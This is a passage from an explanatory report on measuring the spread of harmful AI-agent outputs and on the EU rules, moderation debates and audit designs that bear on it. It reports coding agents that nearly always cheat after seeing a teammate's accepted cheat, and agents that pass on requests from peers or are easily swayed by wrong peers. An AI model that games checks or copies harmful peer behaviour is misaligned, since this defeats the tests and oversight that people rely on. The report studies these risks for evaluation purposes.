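In November 2026, news reports said that five language models were more easily influenced than people. The reports were based on *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Hitz, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which the journal *npj Complexity* published that month. *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes the method.

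The researchers took two earlier surveys of people and gave similar questions to the models. One survey asked 277 people about energy policies and told them what share of others supported each option. The other asked 284 people whether they would switch to a messaging app, given how many people they knew already used it. On the whole, the models needed fewer examples of other people's choices than the survey respondents did before making the same choice as those people.

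Hitz and colleagues then used these responses in 155,520 simulations on 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers. As they replaced more of the people with AI agents, more of the network adopted the policy or app. Even a fairly small share of agents increased adoption. Like the song experiment, these results suggest that models are often easier to sway than people, but the researchers calculated the spread from survey answers rather than observing it on a working platform.

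The simulations also depend on models responding in a network as they do to a survey question. Given Baumann and Starnini's results, it would be useful to check whether the models' thresholds are the same for agents with three friends as for agents with thirty. Faster spread is harmful only if what spreads is harmful, and an app or an energy policy is not necessarily harmful.

### A harm score and a response curve

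A harm score rates one output. A response curve shows how the probability that a model will choose, repeat or act on something changes as the evaluator varies what other agents appear to have done. A developer can measure both before release by testing one model. The model's choice in isolation is the point on the curve where no other agent appears to have chosen yet.

The curve contains information about spread that a harm score lacks. Suppose every agent has three contacts and few contacts in common. An agent that shares a post can pass it to two others, since its third contact is the one it got the post from. In Baumann and Starnini's measurements, when one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared the gun-rights post 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. The reproduction number *R* is therefore 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 for the gun-rights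 post and at most 0.46 for the others. A judge could give all four posts the same harm score, even though only the gun-rights post would spread easily from a single agent. A post with a low *R* at this first step could still cascade later if agents respond much more strongly to several sharers, as in complex contagion.

To predict harm, an evaluator needs to combine the two measurements, for example by scoring a set of outputs for harm and then measuring separate response curves for the harmful and harmless ones. If the curves are the same, selection does not systematically favour harm, although a harmful item may still spread widely by chance in a particular run. If agents respond more readily to the harmful outputs, the evaluator can expect a positive covariance between harm and exposure. The song, word and post-sharing experiments did not include this comparison.

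Vaid's coding experiment comes closer. GPT-5.6 Luna agents rarely cheated after seeing only honest work but nearly always did after seeing an accepted cheat. These results give two points on a response curve for a harmful act. A developer could test for the same jump with one agent and an invented record of its teammates' submissions, but would have to think of including an accepted cheat in that record.

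A flat curve is not necessarily the safest, because other agents are sometimes right. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models by Hussain and Nielbo, in which measures that made models better at resisting wrong peers generally made them worse at learning from correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved both abilities on questions that a model could work out for itself, but the trade-off remained on harder questions and on simple matters of fact. A response test therefore has to include cases where the other agents are right, or a model that ignores them will score well.

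## Which measures can developers and regulators act on?

An accurate measure of harm does little good unless somebody can act on it. Suppose an auditor finds that 5% of what agents read on a network is harmful. The agents' developers can retrain their models, but a different company runs the feed and can reorder it. The share may stay at 5% if neither has a duty to reduce it.

Lawyers have argued for years about this problem in content moderation, where platforms decide which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people.

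### Single decisions and the system behind them

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that the most important moderation decisions come before moderators review individual posts, when a platform designs its ranking and its review process. Regulators often picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply written rules to one post at a time and users can appeal. Douek argues that this picture leads regulators to demand ever more notices, reasons and appeals for individual users, which she calls "accountability theatre".

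In an interview with Justin Hendrix for *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek gave examples of what reviewing single posts can miss. Most of what Russian influence accounts posted around the 2016 US election was unobjectionable, including Bernie Sanders colouring books. The problem was that the accounts worked together, hid who ran them and tried to manipulate the ranking, none of which a moderator can see in one post. Before some tense events, Facebook slowed the spread of popular posts and enforced its rules more strictly, and accepted more mistakes as a result. Reviewing an appeal over one deleted post can't show whether those measures were worth the extra mistakes.

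Appeals also give a distorted picture of a platform's errors. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, once received 20 appeals from people who wanted their own posts restored for every one from someone who wanted another person's post removed. At that ratio, 95% of complaints would concern removals even if Facebook wrongly left posts up as often as it wrongly removed them.

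Douek would rely more on administrative tools. Ari Waldman, reviewing a draft in 2022 for Jotwell, a website on legal scholarship, lists audits, impact assessments, continuous monitoring, and moderation staff who work separately from departments with conflicting goals.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system but denies that other scholars had missed this. Douek cites Klonick's own study of platforms' rules as one of eight works that present moderation as court-like, yet that study described automated screening and outside pressure at length. Klonick's objection about reform is more relevant to measurement. She argues that single decisions are part of any system, and that users could lose protections campaigners fought hard to win if reviewing single decisions and examining the system are treated as alternatives.

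Klonick also doubts that more reporting would end the theatre. She cites research on factories where closer observation led workers to hide more of what they did. And she thinks it is dangerous to let a government agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" in people's speech.

The two positions are easier to combine than the debate's tone suggests. An evaluator can learn about a system from single items if she chooses them herself instead of waiting for complaints. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, suggests that users might get fairer results if platforms spent their resources on reviewing random samples of removals. Such a sample omits harmful posts that stayed up, so the evaluator also needs to sample posts that weren't removed.

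### Can a law limit amplification?

If much of the harm comes from reach, a law could let platforms host a harmful post but penalise them for promoting it. In *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, explains why she doubts this would work.

Some objections to regulating reach are constitutional. In *United States v. Playboy*, a case about pornography on cable television, the US Supreme Court held that a law burdening speech because of its content must pass the same strict test as a law banning it. Congress therefore gains little by restricting a post's reach instead of the post itself. In *Smith v. California*, the court rejected strict liability for booksellers who stocked obscene books, because booksellers afraid of liability would remove lawful books too. Platforms have the same incentive to remove lawful posts. The government of Ecuador, for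 instance, used bogus copyright claims to get critical news reports taken off major US platforms.

Keller also argues that if platforms can reliably recognise illegal posts, a law should make them delete those posts, not just stop promoting them. If they can't, a law against promotion will lead them to demote lawful posts too. Restricting lawful but harmful posts is harder still, because somebody has to define the new category and settle the disputes. After the EU's highest court gave people a right to have some lawful pages about themselves dropped from search results, Google had to assess about 4 million pages.

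These objections concern what a government may order. A company can still limit how far posts travel on its own service, or how many of its own agents can read a message. The objections don't apply to measuring exposure either, although a US law that forced platforms to publish the results might face a legal challenge. Keller notes that at least one appeals court has struck down a similar disclosure rule.

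She is more hopeful about laws that don't depend on a post's content. Privacy law could give users control over which of their data a ranking program uses. Competition law could let them choose a ranking program from another company, so that no single program shaped what so many people see.

She has more reservations about a "circuit breaker", which would stop a platform from promoting any post that reached a set number of views or spread too quickly. It would hold back urgent news, such as the video of George Floyd's death, and favour people who already have an audience. It would also do nothing about harm that builds slowly.

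A low rate of harmful outputs is reassuring only if there is a cap on how many times each output can be read. Among AI agents, a circuit breaker would provide that cap. If agents write a million messages and 0.1% are harmful, a cap of 500 readers per message limits harmful exposures to 500,000. The cap has to include altered copies, because a counter that matches only identical text would restart from zero with every paraphrase.

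### What European law counts

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms have duties about single posts, and the largest ones also have duties about their systems.

A platform that removes a post must give its author "a clear and specific statement of reasons" and a chance to appeal. Keller, who examined a draft of the law, estimated that YouTube would have to do this about four billion times a year for comments alone. The resulting records cover what the platform did but don't show what people saw.

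The duties about systems come from Articles 34 and 35. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes these articles as requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks from the design and use of their services. The blog EU Law Analysis (2025) lists related duties, including independent audits, data access for researchers and the option of a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

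The European Commission has begun to enforce these duties. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* describes a preliminary finding against TikTok in February over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok called the finding "entirely meritless".

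In November the Commission objected to TikTok's main feed again, this time over a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The Commission's finding is also preliminary. A rabbit hole effect comes from a sequence of recommendations, so a reviewer who scored the videos one at a time might pass them all.

The case that comes closest to measuring exposure concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission says that millions of deceptive advertisements produced billions of views in the EU. Calculating prevalence would also require the total number of views. But the Commission's complaint is that Meta assessed and reduced the risk poorly, so the Commission doesn't have to prove how many views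 the scams would have had under a neutral baseline.

Most of the remedies it suggests act on advertisers or single advertisements, while the view count establishes how serious the problem is. Meta could verify who is behind the advertisements, make them easier to report and train its reviewers better. Meta can still contest the finding, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

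The EU's AI Act puts its systemic-risk duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer, through companies that build products on its model, to the people who use those products. A fault that many products inherit could therefore qualify even if no agent copied another. Recital 110, one of the Act's explanatory passages, also mentions self-replicating models and events that set off chain reactions.

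In practice, whether the duties cover a model depends little on how far its outputs spread. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

### What developers have to report

Developers can show that they comply with these duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which its chairs and vice-chairs describe as voluntary. In the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers to define levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, and to decide which levels are acceptable.

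The chapter lists reach, cascading effects, the number of users, collusion and interactions with other AI systems as matters to consider when identifying risks. Developers must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. They can give these estimates in words such as "moderate", so they can take spread into account without measuring it.

The code also lets developers add "other suitable metrics" to their risk levels. For risks outside four named areas (weapons such as chemical and biological ones, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), they may use different criteria if capability levels don't suit the risk. For example, a developer could promise not to release a model if a harmful test message had a reproduction number above 1 among its agents.

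Before release, developers send the EU's AI Office a report with the results of all evaluations relevant to systemic risk. For each evaluation, they include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If 1% of outputs are harmful, there is a 95% chance that five samples contain none, so the samples do little to reveal rare behaviour. This isn't a serious flaw, because they are meant to help the office interpret the results. A developer that has measured relevant spread among agents must report the result, but the code doesn't specifically require that measurement.

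Developers already know how to make some of these measurements. For *Mind Viruses*, Anthropic researchers helped measure how often agents pass on a request. A developer could repeat that test on each new model and publish the result next to the model's per-output harm rates.

The code calls for monitoring after release and suggests methods such as watching public forums and using watermarks or other records of where an output came from. Developers could use these methods to find copies of their models' outputs, although thorough paraphrasing may remove a watermark.

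### Who holds the missing data?

No single party normally has everything an evaluator needs.

| | What it can record | What it can change | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Outputs produced through its own service | Training, safeguards and access | Who reads an output later |
| Platform | Posts, rankings, votes and views | The feed, sharing limits and visible like counts | Which model wrote a post, and what agents remember |
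| Operator of the agents | Messages, memory files and documents the agents load | Memory, tools and who can contact whom | Who reads the agents' posts on other services |

If people download a model and run it themselves, even the developer may never see its outputs.

X is an exception because the same group of companies controls both the platform and the AI model Grok. A company in this position can follow an output from the model to the people who read it. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of using Grok on X and extended an older investigation into the platform's recommendations.

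Outsiders may struggle to check a company's figures. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that the European Commission imposed the fine in December 2025 partly because X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data independently and its formal access process created further obstacles.

A company that runs a smaller agent network might keep excellent records but have no duty to share them. The DSA's systemic-risk duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, while about 17,000 people operated the agents on Moltbook in its first weeks. The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the model's provider, not on a separate company that runs the network. Unless these rules change, an evaluator would probably need that company's consent, or a contract in which developers or customers require access to the records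 as a condition of taking part.

Operators also have good reason not to hand over everything, since an agent's memory may contain its owner's private documents. They could instead give each output a code number and report which numbers an agent loaded, when it loaded them and whether it saved them. The platform could supply the public posts that match those numbers. To compare models, the evaluator would also need a label showing which model wrote each post. The code of practice mentions such labels as one way to make networks of agents safer.

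### A combined report for one agent platform

Suppose an auditor has these records for a platform like Moltbook and wants to report on one week. She draws 5,000 posts at random, with every post equally likely, and 5,000 exposures at random. The same judge scores both samples. She also calculates the share of all exposures that went to the most-seen 1% of posts.

She then reruns the population in a closed copy of the platform. In half of the runs, agents see like counts and the feed puts popular posts first. In the other half, she hides the likes and shuffles the feed. She needs several runs of each kind, because one lucky post can dominate a single run. Her results might look like this:

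| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Harmful share of posts | 1.0% |
| Harmful share of exposures | 3.0% |
| Share of exposures going to the top 1% of posts | 40% |
| Harmful share of exposures in reruns with likes and ranking | 2.8% |
| Harmful share of exposures in reruns without them | 1.2% |

Sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points either way for the first figure and 0.5 for the second, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful posts get about three times as many exposures each as harmless ones. The reruns suggest that likes and ranking cause most of that difference, so the platform is best placed to reduce it. The developers can still work on the 1.0%, and if the posts were labeled, the auditor could tell each developer how much of it came from their model.

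If hiding the likes and shuffling the feed had left the harmful share at 2.8%, she would conclude instead that the agents were choosing harmful posts for their content and that changing those parts of the feed would not help. Developers or operators would have to change how the agents choose posts, perhaps with a short warning like the one that protected agents in *Mind Viruses*.

The top share can help reduce the work of review by showing how much exposure comes from the most-seen posts. On a platform with 100,000 posts a week, reviewing the 1,000 most-seen posts would cover 40% of exposures. This is worthwhile only if those posts account for much of the harmful exposure, which the auditor can check using her second sample.

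She should compare the two kinds of rerun with each other rather than with the live platform, which also has old memories and people steering their agents. The live figure is still a useful check. If the reruns with likes and ranking had produced 1.2% instead of 2.8%, the copy would be missing something important about the real network.

Besides these percentages, the report needs to include a raw count of the most severe outputs found by any method, and to compare the agents' answers with one another to detect group harms like the bank run.

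Klonick's warning about performance applies here too. A platform that knew which week the auditor would examine could turn down its ranking that week and restore it afterwards. The auditor should pick the week at random after it has ended, and work from logs that the platform can't edit.
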